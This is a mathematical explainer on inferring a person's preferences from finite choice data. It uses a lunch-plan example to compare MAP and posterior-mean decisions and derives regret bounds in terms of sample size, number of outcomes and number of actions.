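# Regret bounds for inferring a person's preferences from finite choice data: MAP estimates and posterior decisions

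## The problem: from observed choices to a decision

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from a record of their choices. Economists do it with purchases, psychologists with experiments, and AI developers with people's votes between two answers from a language model. The record is finite and often short, and several explanations of the person's choices usually fit it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a few actions often don't identify a single set of preferences, because the person may also hold false beliefs or give in to temptation.

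A system that has to act on a record of a person's choices can pick the most probable account of their preferences, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and act as if it were true. The resulting action is the *MAP decision*. Alternatively, the system can weight every account by its probability and take the action with the highest average payoff, which is the *posterior decision*. Both approaches appear in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2007 method by Ramachandran and Amir that averages over sampled reward functions and a 2011 method by Choi and Kim that looks for the single most probable one.

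*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a flight-booking task that shows how much uncertainty a short record of choices leaves. A simulated traveller, one of 624 possible types, picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and an assistant tries to predict the picks. The ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 types as equally likely and never commits to "a single most likely reward function". It predicts 58% of picks correctly after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing, so even ideal reasoning still gets about one pick in five wrong. The task also poses a problem for the MAP rule, because the paper counts each type as either compatible with a pick or not, which leaves all the compatible types tied for most probable.

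### Ten lunches

In a smaller case, where every quantity is easy to compute, an assistant program manages a person's weekday lunches. Over ten days, the person has picked from the same five dishes: curry four times, pasta three times, salad twice, soup once, and fish never.

The five dishes form the *outcome set*, of size $K=5$, and the ten picks are the *choice data* $D$, with $n=10$. The person's *choice distribution* $p=(p_1,\dots,p_5)$ lists the probability of picking each dish on a given day, in the order above, so $p_5$ is the probability of fish. The assistant does not know $p$. For now, an "account of the person" is a candidate value of $p$.

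The *prior* is the probability that the assistant gives to each account before the first lunch. Here it is uniform, so every list of five non-negative numbers that add up to one has the same density. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if a given account is true. If the picks are independent, it is proportional to $p_1^4\,p_2^3\,p_3^2\,p_4$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it adds up to one. This gives the *posterior*, here a Dirichlet distribution (the standard family of distributions over such lists) with parameters $(5,4,3,2,1)$. The MAP estimate is the list with the highest posterior density. The *posterior mean* is the average list under the posterior, and for a Dirichlet distribution its entries are the parameters divided by their sum, here 15.

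| Dish | Times chosen | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 4 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Pasta | 3 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Salad | 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Soup | 1 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |

Under a uniform prior, the MAP estimate is the observed frequencies. The posterior mean is what the frequencies would be if the person had picked every dish one extra time.

Now the assistant has to do something. If action $a$ pays $u(a,y)$ on a day when the person wants dish $y$, its payoff under the choice distribution $p$ is

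$$U(a,p)=\sum_y p(y)\,u(a,y).$$

Suppose the assistant must subscribe to one of two meal plans. The four-dish plan leaves out fish, so it has utility 1 on days when the person wants another dish and 0 on days when they want fish. The five-dish plan includes fish but costs slightly more, so it has utility 0.95 every day. Then $U(\text{four},p)=1-p_5$ and $U(\text{five},p)=0.95$, where $p_5$ is the probability that the person wants fish on a given day. The four-dish plan is better exactly when the person wants fish on fewer than one day in twenty.

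The MAP estimate puts fish at zero, so the MAP decision is the four-dish plan, with an apparent payoff of 1. Averaged over the posterior, that plan's payoff is $1-1/15\approx 0.933$, less than the five-dish plan's 0.95, so the posterior decision is the five-dish plan. If the task were instead to guess tomorrow's dish, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, both rules would choose curry.

### Regret, and why averaging wins on average

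The *regret* of an action is what the person loses because the assistant did not know $p$:

$$R(a,p)=\max_b U(b,p)-U(a,p).$$

The four-dish plan has regret $p_5-0.05$ if the person wants fish more often than one day in twenty, and no regret otherwise. The five-dish plan has regret $0.05-p_5$ if the person wants fish less often than that, and no regret otherwise.

A decision rule $\delta$ maps the observed data to an action, so its regret for a given person depends on which ten lunches the assistant saw. The rule's expected regret at $p$ is the average of its regret over the possible data. *Bayes regret* is the average of this expected regret over the prior, and *maximum regret* is its largest value over all $p$.

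No rule has lower Bayes regret than the posterior decision, provided that the prior and the model of choice are right. The proof takes two lines. Given the data, the expected regret of action $a$ is

$$E[R(a,p)\mid D]=E\big[\max_b U(b,p)\mid D\big]-E[U(a,p)\mid D],$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every $a$, so the action with the highest expected payoff has the lowest expected regret. Bayes regret is the average of this quantity over all possible data, and a rule that minimises it for each data set also minimises the average. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, calls the result famous and adds a condition: the decision maker must be free to use any rule at all. And because $U$ is linear in $p$, the expected payoff of an action equals its payoff at the posterior mean, so with payoffs of this form the assistant can forget the rest of the posterior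 once it has the last column of the table.

The MAP decision can have higher expected regret and still be more likely than not to be right, so it is easy to read too much into the theorem. *Derivation.* After the ten lunches, the posterior probability that $p_5$ exceeds $t$ is $(1-t)^{14}$. Integrating this from 0.05 to 1 gives the four-dish plan an expected regret of $0.95^{15}/15\approx 0.031$. The five-dish plan's expected payoff is $1/60$ higher, so its expected regret is $1/60$ lower, or about 0.014. But the four-dish plan, which is the MAP decision, is right for this person if $p_5$ is below 0.05, and the probability of that is $1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51$. It has higher expected regret because its mistakes can be much bigger.

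So the guarantee holds on average over people drawn from the prior, but not for each person. For example, someone who never eats fish loses 0.05 a day under the posterior decision and nothing under the MAP decision. If the prior or the model of how people choose is wrong, the MAP decision can do better even on average.

### When nobody can vouch for the prior

The uniform prior assumes that, before we observe any lunches, a person wants fish one day in five on average. Another common default sets all five Dirichlet parameters to one half. With the same ten lunches, the posterior mean for fish is then $0.5/12.5=0.04$, which is below the threshold, so the posterior decision switches to the four-dish plan even though only the prior has changed.

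This is why Manski, an econometrician who works on medical treatment choice, prefers to judge rules by maximum regret. He accepts averaging over a prior that someone can defend, but he objects that Bayesians have long struggled to say where such priors should come from, that they have not agreed on a default, and that the choice of prior affects the decision. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he quotes the Bayesian statistician James Berger's warning that an analysis may be rational by the axioms and still "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is inappropriate. Maximum regret needs no prior. It is the furthest a rule can fall short of the best action, whatever the person is like, so a rule with low maximum regret is close to optimal for everyone.

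The lunch case shows how much the choice of criterion matters. *Derivation.* With the uniform prior and ten picks, the posterior decision is always the five-dish plan, because even a record with no fish gives a posterior mean for fish of $1/15$, which is above the threshold. It would take sixteen lunches without fish to bring the mean below the threshold. The regret of this decision is greatest, at 0.05, for a person who never wants fish. The MAP rule buys the four-dish plan only after ten lunches without fish. For a person above the threshold, this happens with probability $(1-p_5)^{10}$ and results in regret of $p_5-0.05$, so the expected regret peaks at about 0.020, when $p_5$ is about 0.14. Below the threshold, the MAP rule's expected regret stays under 0.006.

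Under the prior, $p_5$ exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^4$, so the always-five rule has Bayes regret $0.05-(1-0.95^5)/5\approx 0.0048$. The MAP rule acts differently only after ten fishless lunches, which have probability $2/7$ under the prior. Its regret is then higher by $1/60$ on average, so its Bayes regret is about 0.0048 higher than that of the always-five rule.

| Rule, with ten picks | Bayes regret | Maximum regret |
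|---|---|---|
| MAP decision | 0.0095 | 0.020 |
| Posterior decision, uniform prior | 0.0048 | 0.050 |

The MAP rule has twice the Bayes regret of the posterior decision and less than half its maximum regret. Other payoffs or priors would give other rankings, because the payoffs here put the threshold where the uniform prior outweighs the evidence from ten lunches. Even so, the claim that the posterior decision is optimal is incomplete without the average over which it is optimal.

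The maximin criterion is related to maximum regret but more pessimistic. It picks the rule with the best worst-case payoff. Here it would always buy the five-dish plan, because any rule that sometimes buys the other plan yields less than 0.95 for some possible person, however many fishless lunches it requires first. The statistician Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that a maximin decision maker can end up ignoring any amount of evidence.

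The MAP rule is an example of what Manski calls *as-if optimization*, which means computing a point estimate and then optimising as if it were accurate. He warns that defenders of this practice usually cite theorems about what happens as the sample grows without limit, and these do not establish that it works well with ten observations. To know that, one has to compute the regret at the sample size in hand.

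### From frequencies to utilities

So far an account of the person has been a bare list of probabilities. Often the analyst wants something behind the list: how much the person values each outcome. A *noisy-choice model* supplies the link. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common version a person who assigns utility $v(y)$ to outcome $y$ picks it with probability

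$$p(y)=\frac{e^{\alpha v(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\alpha v(y')}}.$$

As Evans and colleagues explain, $\alpha$ sets how noisy the choices are. At $\alpha=0$ the person picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With two options and $\alpha=1$, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ is $1/(1+e^{-(v_i-v_j)})$. If the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on until every option is ranked, the result is the Plackett–Luce model. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent description, in which the person adds independent random noise to each utility, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the option with the largest total. They also note that only differences between utilities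 matter, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing observable. Developers who fit a *reward model* to human comparisons usually keep the Bradley–Terry formula and compute $v$ with a neural network.

With $\alpha=1$, the MAP estimate from the ten lunches puts the utility of curry $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ above that of soup, and the utility of fish at minus infinity. Ten lunches are too little evidence for such an extreme conclusion. We can avoid it by placing a prior directly on the utilities. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* shows that with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero, the MAP estimate is the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty on the squared utilities. This penalty keeps the utilities finite.

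The optimality proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the form of the payoff. If the payoff is linear in the utilities, the posterior decision is the best action for the posterior mean utility. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this for sequences of actions, adapting Ramachandran and Amir, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the equivalent result that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function has the lowest Bayesian regret. The same holds in the flight task, where a flight's utility is a weighted sum of its four features. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that the ideal assistant can respond to its mean belief about each weight. They attribute this to the assistant treating the features as independent, but the weighted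 sum is enough by itself.

All of this takes picks as evidence of what people value, and hurried or tired people do not always pick what they value.

### Two things called MAP

MAP has a second, easily confused meaning in work on text generation, where *MAP decoding* means producing the single most probable response. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the peak of the distribution of human responses, and compares it with choosing the response that has the highest expected utility against a response drawn from that distribution. This expected utility is the payoff $U(a,p)$ with responses as the actions.

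In the lunch case, the MAP estimate is the whole list $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0)$, the most probable account of the person, while the person's most probable choice is a single dish, curry. Serving the most probable choice can be a mistake even when there is no uncertainty about the person. Suppose the assistant knew that the list was correct and could also serve a pasta salad with a payoff of 0.9 on pasta days and salad days, and 0 on other days. The expected payoff would be 0.40 for curry and $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$ for the pasta salad. A system can keep the full posterior and still serve only the most probable dish, or use only the MAP estimate and still compare all the dishes by expected payoff.

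## How regret depends on the number of choices and outcomes

Direct calculation gives the regret of each rule for ten lunches and two meal plans, but it is rarely practical with a thousand outcomes and a long list of actions. The usual substitute is a bound, which is a limit on the regret that holds for any person, in terms of the number of choices $n$, the number of outcomes $K$ and the number of actions $M$. Of the two main upper bounds, one grows with the square root of $K$ and the other with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. They can differ by a factor of seven when $K$ and $M$ are both a thousand.

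In this section, the person's picks are independent draws from a fixed choice distribution $p$, the system is given the payoffs $u(a,y)$, and every payoff lies between 0 and 1. The regret rates are different when the data are comparisons between two options, as they usually are for reward models.

### From estimation error to regret

Let $q$ be any estimate of $p$, let $\hat a$ be the best action under $q$, and let $a^*$ be the best action under the true $p$. The estimate $q$ is the MAP estimate for the MAP decision and the posterior mean for the posterior decision.

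*Derivation.* Adding and subtracting the estimated payoffs splits the regret into three parts:

$$R(\hat a,p)=\big[U(a^*,p)-U(a^*,q)\big]+\big[U(a^*,q)-U(\hat a,q)\big]+\big[U(\hat a,q)-U(\hat a,p)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest payoff under $q$. Dropping it and collecting the other two gives

$$R(\hat a,p)\le\sum_y\big(p(y)-q(y)\big)\big(u(a^*,y)-u(\hat a,y)\big)\le\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|.$$

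The last step holds because two payoffs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1.

The sum on the right is the $\ell_1$ distance between $p$ and $q$, which is twice their *total variation distance*. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) explains that total variation distance bounds the error in the mean of every function with values between 0 and 1. The payoff of an action is such a mean, so if the distance is $\varepsilon$, the system can underrate the best action by at most $\varepsilon$ and overrate the action it chooses by at most $\varepsilon$. *Retain or Consolidate?* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a language agent should compress its memory, proves the general result that acting on estimated payoffs loses at most $2\varepsilon$ if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

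Without further assumptions, the inequality cannot be improved. Take two outcomes and two actions, each of which has utility 1 on its own outcome and 0 on the other. If the estimate is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the truth is $(\tfrac12+e,\tfrac12-e)$, the two actions have equal estimated value. Choosing the second gives a regret of $2e$, which equals the $\ell_1$ distance between the estimate and the truth. However, a large estimation error does not always cause regret. A system that estimates curry at 0.9 when the true value is 0.4 still serves the right dish if curry is the favourite.

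### The cost of covering every payoff

The next step is to find how far the observed frequencies are likely to be from $p$. Under a uniform prior, these frequencies are the MAP estimate. Let $N_y$ be the number of times the person picked $y$. It has a binomial distribution, so $N_y/n$ has mean $p(y)$ and variance $p(y)(1-p(y))/n$. An average absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation, so

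$$E\left|\frac{N_y}{n}-p(y)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{p(y)(1-p(y))}{n}}.$$

Summing over the $K$ outcomes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E\sum_y\left|\frac{N_y}{n}-p(y)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}\sum_y p(y)(1-p(y))}\le\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{n}}.$$

The final step uses $\sum_y p(y)^2 \ge 1/K$, which gives $\sum_y p(y)(1-p(y)) \le 1-1/K$. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, call this bound well known. Together with the regret inequality, it limits the expected regret of acting on the observed frequencies to $\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$ for any person and any payoffs. The posterior mean under a uniform prior lies within $2(K-1)/(n+K)$ of the frequencies in $\ell_1$ distance, so its bound has the same order once $n$ is at least $K$.

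For the ten lunches, the bound is $\sqrt{4/10}\approx 0.63$, more than thirty times the MAP rule's maximum regret of 0.020 in the meal-plan problem. The gap is large because the bound holds for every set of payoffs, including those that can produce more regret than the two meal plans.

The $\ell_1$ distance in a given sample can exceed its expectation, but probably not by much. Changing one of the $n$ picks moves the distance by at most $2/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, it exceeds its expectation by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 10,000 choices and $\delta=0.05$, this extra term is about 0.024. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) collects simple proofs of how many samples such guarantees need and calls the results "folklore facts".

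### Could a better estimator help?

Perhaps the factor $\sqrt K$ is the fault of the observed frequencies, and a cleverer estimate would avoid it. Statisticians settle such questions with the *minimax* error, which is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve. For a fixed outcome set and a growing number of choices, Han and colleagues give the minimax $\ell_1$ error exactly. It approaches

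$$\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)}{\pi n}}\approx 0.80\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{n}},$$

and the observed frequencies attain it, so in this limit no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error.

The upper bound behind the constant 0.80 is loose at realistic sample sizes. Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues (2015) derived it in *On Learning Distributions from their Samples*. Han and colleagues quote it as tighter than $\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$, but it has a second term, $2K^{1/2}(K-1)^{1/4}/n^{3/4}$. With 1,000 outcomes and 10,000 choices, the two terms add up to 0.61, while $\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$ is 0.32. The two-term bound becomes smaller only at about 9,600 choices per outcome. The limiting value, $0.80\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$, is still a good guide to the error itself. For a person who is equally likely to choose each of the 1,000 outcomes, it and the exact binomial formula both give an expected $\ell_1$ error of 0.25.

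When the outcome set grows along with the data, the constants are less precise but the conclusion is similar. Han and colleagues prove that if $n$ and $K$ grow in proportion, with many choices per outcome, every estimator has a worst-case error of at least about $0.21\sqrt{K/n}$. If $n$ grows more slowly than $K$, no estimator converges to the truth. In their finite-sample version, the correction terms outweigh the main term at $K=1{,}000$, and the bound becomes informative only with tens of thousands of outcomes.

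Other error measures lead to other estimators. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* $\sum_y p(y)\ln\big(p(y)/q(y)\big)$ is infinite if the estimate gives probability zero to an outcome that the person sometimes picks. The raw frequencies do this for any such outcome missing from the data, so their error can be infinite. *Doubly-Competitive Distribution Estimation* reports the minimax values and the estimators that achieve them. These estimators add a constant to every count before rescaling, as the posterior mean for the lunches does with a constant of 1.

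| Error measure | Setting | Minimax expected error, leading term | Attained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ distance | $K$ fixed, $n$ large | $\sqrt{2(K-1)/(\pi n)}$ | Observed frequencies |
| $\ell_1$ distance | Any number of outcomes, entropy at most $H$ | $H/\ln n$ | Frequencies with rare outcomes set to zero |
| KL divergence | Many choices per outcome | $(K-1)/(2n)$ | A variant of adding 3/4 to each count |
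| KL divergence | Many outcomes per choice | $\ln(K/n)$ | Adding a constant to each count |

Pinsker's inequality bounds the $\ell_1$ distance by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the KL divergence of $(K-1)/(2n)$ in the third row limits the expected $\ell_1$ error to $\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$, which is the basic bound again. A lower bound in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) confirms the order of the divergence for finite samples. For any estimator, there is a person for whom the divergence is at least a constant times $K/n$ with probability at least one half. The constant is about $4.1\times10^{-6}$, compared with $1/2$ in the limit, so the result establishes the rate but gives almost no information about the size of the divergence.

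The second row, from Han and colleagues, covers outcome sets of any size, provided that the entropy, a measure of how widely the person's choices spread, is bounded. The observed frequencies have an error of $2H/\ln n$ here, twice the minimax error. Halving either error requires squaring the number of choices, for example from a thousand to a million. The better estimator discards every outcome below a frequency threshold, so its entries may not add up to one. This doesn't matter if the estimate is used only to choose actions, because the regret inequality doesn't require $q$ to sum to one.

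### A fixed list of actions

The factor $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable in estimating the choice distribution, so any improvement has to come from the other side of the inequality. The system only has to rank $M$ actions, each with a single number as its payoff, so it does not need the whole distribution.

*Derivation.* Under the observed frequencies, the estimated payoff of action $a$ is the average of what it would have earned on the person's past picks $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$:

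$$U(a,\hat p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u(a,Y_i).$$

These are $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, each with mean $U(a,p)$. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of such values misses its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of $M$ averages misses by that much is at most $M$ times as large. Setting $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}=\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/(2n)}$. Acting on estimates that are all within $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

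$$R(\hat a,p)\le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of outcomes does not appear in this bound, because an average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ whether the person chose among five dishes or five million. If the actions are the outcomes themselves, as when an assistant recommends one dish out of $K$, then $M=K$ and the bound depends on the number of outcomes, but only through the logarithm, because $K$ averages must all be accurate. Payoffs can also lie between 0 and 1, so recommending ramen to someone who wanted udon may be worth 0.8.

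The proof uses the observed frequencies, so it applies to the MAP decision under a uniform prior. A posterior mean also shifts towards the prior, which can change the ranking of the actions when the outcome set is large.

For 1,000 outcomes, 1,000 actions, 10,000 choices and $\delta=0.05$, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound on regret | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$, on average | Every set of payoffs | 0.32 |
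| The same plus $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, with 95% probability | Every set of payoffs | 0.34 |
| $2\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/(2n)}$, with 95% probability | 1,000 actions listed in advance | 0.046 |

A regret of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 is serious, while 0.046 might be tolerable. Reducing the first bound to 0.05 requires about 400,000 choices, and reducing the third to 0.05 requires about 8,500. Doubling the number of outcomes doubles the number of choices required for the first bound. Doubling the number of actions adds about 550 choices to the number required for the third.

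The two bounds have the same order when there is an action for every subset of the outcomes. Then $M=2^K$, so $\ln M=K\ln 2$ and the logarithmic bound is of order $\sqrt{K/n}$. With the numbers above it is 0.37, slightly worse than the other bound's 0.34. For the same reason, the logarithmic bound requires the payoffs to be set in advance. Somebody who sets them after seeing the data can choose them to exploit errors in the frequencies, and then only the bound with $K$ still applies.

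### Guessing the next pick

One common payoff removes even the logarithm. If an action earns 1 when it matches the person's pick and 0 otherwise, then its payoff is just $p(a)$, and what matters is the largest error in any single frequency. The squared errors of all the frequencies add up to $\big(1-\sum_y p(y)^2\big)/n$ on average, which is less than $1/n$. The largest one cannot exceed the sum, so the expected largest error is below $1/\sqrt n$ for any number of outcomes. Kontorovich and Painsky (2024), in *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm*, start from the matching high-probability statement: with probability at least $1-\delta$, no frequency is off by more than

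$$\sqrt{\frac1n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Doubling this gives a regret bound of 0.044 for 10,000 choices, barely below the 0.046 from Hoeffding's inequality. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound without $K$ is smaller only above about 490 outcomes. For the five lunch dishes, the logarithm adds less to the bound than the constant that replaces it.

*Improved Distribution Estimation in ℓ∞* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Livshitz, 2026) proves that, for large enough $n$, the expected error in estimating a person's choice frequencies is largest, up to a constant factor, when the person picks each of two outcomes half the time. The error is smaller when choices spread over thousands of outcomes, because each frequency is then small and varies little. The paper also gives a bound that depends only on the observed frequencies, so an analyst need not assume the worst case, but it leaves the bound's constants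 unspecified.

### A limit on every rule

So far, $\sqrt{K/n}$ has been a lower bound on estimation error and an upper bound on regret. Neither bound proves that regret must be this large, because a system can estimate badly and still act well. Proving that regret must sometimes be this large requires a decision problem in which every small estimation error adds separately to regret.

Suppose a canteen sorts $K$ dishes into $K/2$ pairs and has room for one dish from each pair. The payoff is 1 if the dish the person wants is in stock and 0 otherwise. The person is equally likely to want a dish from any pair, but one dish in each pair is slightly more likely than the other. The favourite has probability $(1+b)/K$ and the other has probability $(1-b)/K$. Stocking the less likely dish from a pair lowers the expected payoff by $2b/K$, so the regret equals $b$ times the share of pairs in which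 the canteen stocks the less likely dish.

*Derivation.* Let a fair coin decide the favourite in each pair. If $m$ of the picks fall in a given pair, the canteen has to tell a coin with bias $+b$ from one with bias $-b$ after $m$ tosses. Picks from other pairs do not help. Any rule errs with probability at least $(1-V_m)/2$, where $V_m$ is the total variation distance between the two possible distributions of the tosses. By Pinsker's inequality,

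$$V_m\le\sqrt{\frac m2\,b\ln\frac{1+b}{1-b}}\le b\sqrt{1.04\,m}\qquad\text{for } b\le\tfrac13.$$

On average $m$ is $2n/K$, and since the square root is concave, the average of $V_m$ is at most $b\sqrt{2.08\,n/K}$. Now set the lean to $b=\tfrac13\sqrt{K/n}$, which is at most $\tfrac13$ when $n\ge K$. The average distance is then below 0.481, so the canteen gets more than 25.9% of the pairs wrong on average. Its expected regret is at least

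$$0.259\times\tfrac13\sqrt{\frac Kn}\approx 0.086\sqrt{\frac Kn}.$$

This is an average over the coin flips, so every rule has expected regret at least this large for some pattern of favourites. With the coin flips as its prior, the posterior decision stocks whichever dish of each pair the person has picked more often. No rule has lower Bayes regret, so even a system with the correct prior and unlimited computing power has Bayes regret on the order of $\sqrt{K/n}$ here. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound because the canteen has $2^{K/2}$ possible stock lists, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $K$.

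Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, solve the same problem exactly for a classifier that assigns one of two labels to each of $d$ objects after $m$ examples. With $d=K/2$ and $m=n$, their simple bound of $0.125\sqrt{d/m}$ becomes $0.088\sqrt{K/n}$, close to the one above. Their sharp bound, for many choices per pair, is $0.16997\sqrt{d/m}$, or about $0.12\sqrt{K/n}$. They also show that majority voting attains the sharp bound, so in the canteen problem no rule has lower worst-case regret than acting on the observed frequencies, apart from a small difference due to ties.

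With 1,000 dishes and 10,000 choices, the worst-case regret is at least 0.028 by the simple bound and about 0.038 with the sharp constant. The general upper bound is 0.32, about eight times 0.038. The rate $\sqrt{K/n}$ is therefore right for problems of this kind, but the constant in the upper bound is too large.

A limit of the same form holds when a person learns how far to trust an AI system. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies yes-or-no decisions by someone who has their own confidence and sees the AI's. With $h$ levels of human confidence and $b$ of AI confidence, the worst-case total regret over $T$ decisions is at least of order $\sqrt{hbT}$, or $\sqrt{hb/T}$ per decision. Each combination of levels is a separate question, like each pair of dishes.

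Structure in the problem can lower this limit. If the chance of a positive outcome never falls as the human's or the AI's confidence rises, the best policy for each level of human confidence is a single threshold on the AI's confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this and has total regret of order $\sqrt{hT\log T}$, with no dependence on $b$. On data from two studies with human participants, making this assumption reduced regret even where it held only approximately. A noisy-choice model that is roughly right can similarly reduce regret when inferring preferences, because it replaces $K$ free probabilities with a few feature weights, such as the four that describe the traveller in the flight-booking task.

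### When one action clearly leads

The canteen problem is hard because the person barely cares which dish of each pair is in stock. Regret falls faster when the preferences are stronger, and there are two ways to measure their strength.

One is how often the best action fails. In the canteen, let $L^*$ be the probability that the person wants a dish that even the best stock list leaves out. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner whose regret, with probability $1-\delta$, is at most a constant times

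$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is again the number of pairs. The formula matches a lower bound that holds for every learner, including randomised ones. If the person always wants the same dish from each pair, then $L^*=0$ and only the second term remains, so ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of ten instead of about three. The proof gives a constant of $7\times10^8$, so the result describes the shape of the curve and cannot predict the regret of an actual system.

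The other measure is the gap $\Delta$ by which the best action beats the runner-up, and for a fixed list of actions it gives an even faster rate. *Derivation.* The system wrongly prefers action $c$ to $a^*$ only if $c$ would have earned at least as much on the observed picks. The difference $u(c,Y_i)-u(a^*,Y_i)$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and has a mean of $-\Delta$ or less, so its average over the data would have to exceed its mean by at least $\Delta$. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, for values in a range of width 2, limits the probability of that to $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. There are $M-1$ wrong actions, so

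$$P(\hat a\ne a^*)\le(M-1)\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

Regret never exceeds 1, so the bound on the chance of a wrong action also bounds expected regret. With 1,000 actions and a gap of 0.1, the bound falls to 5% after about 2,000 choices and to about $2\times10^{-19}$ after 10,000. With a gap of 0.01, reaching 5% takes a hundred times as many choices, about 200,000.

Mistakes also cause less regret when the gap $\Delta$ is small. With two actions, the expected regret is at most $\Delta e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$, the regret from a mistake times a bound on its probability. This is largest at $\Delta=1/\sqrt n$, where it equals about $0.61/\sqrt n$. Regret in a two-action problem is therefore highest when a person's preference is just too weak to detect from the data, and lower when the preference is much weaker or much stronger.

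Ten lunches are too few for the exponential term to lower the bound much. The MAP rule had its highest regret for the person who eats fish on 14% of days. For that person, the five-dish plan is better by 0.09, and the bound on the chance of a wrong choice is 0.96. The actual chance is the probability of ten lunches without fish, $0.86^{10}\approx 0.22$.

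## Where the MAP estimate and the posterior mean part

When payoffs are linear in the choice distribution, the posterior decision depends only on the posterior mean, and the MAP decision depends only on the posterior mode, the point where the density peaks. The two decisions can therefore differ only if the mean and mode differ. The mean and mode nearly coincide when there are many choices per outcome, but they can be far apart when there are few. Either rule may then be the one that fails badly, depending on the person and the prior.

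### Imaginary picks

A symmetric Dirichlet prior has one parameter, $\alpha>0$, and gives each choice distribution a density proportional to $\prod_y p_y^{\alpha-1}$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the uniform prior. Larger values favour people who spread their choices evenly, and values below 1 favour people who stick to a few outcomes. If the person picked outcome $y$ a total of $n_y$ times, the likelihood adds $n_y$ to each exponent, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution. Its mean and mode are

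$$\text{mean}_y=\frac{n_y+\alpha}{n+K\alpha},\qquad \text{mode}_y=\frac{n_y+\alpha-1}{n+K\alpha-K}.$$

The parameter acts like adding $\alpha$ imaginary picks of each outcome to the real ones. The mean includes all the picks, while the mode leaves out one per outcome.

The mode formula holds only if $n_y+\alpha\ge 1$ for every outcome, so it fails when $\alpha$ is below 1 and the person has never picked some outcome. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, for example, the formula would give fish a probability of $-0.5/7.5\approx-0.07$ after the ten lunches. The density grows without limit as the probability of fish approaches zero, so it has no maximum and there is no MAP estimate. The mean formula works for every positive $\alpha$.

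Raising $\alpha$ by 1 exactly makes up for the missing pick, so the mode for $\alpha=2$ equals the mean for $\alpha=1$. In *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models*, Asuncion, Welling and colleagues (2012) noticed the same offset in topic models, which estimate how often each word occurs under each subject in a collection of texts. They compared several fitting methods, including MAP, on seven collections, and the differences in predictive accuracy shrank considerably once each method had a well-chosen prior parameter. Comparing the two rules therefore means little unless both use the same prior. Below, $\alpha=1$ unless stated otherwise.

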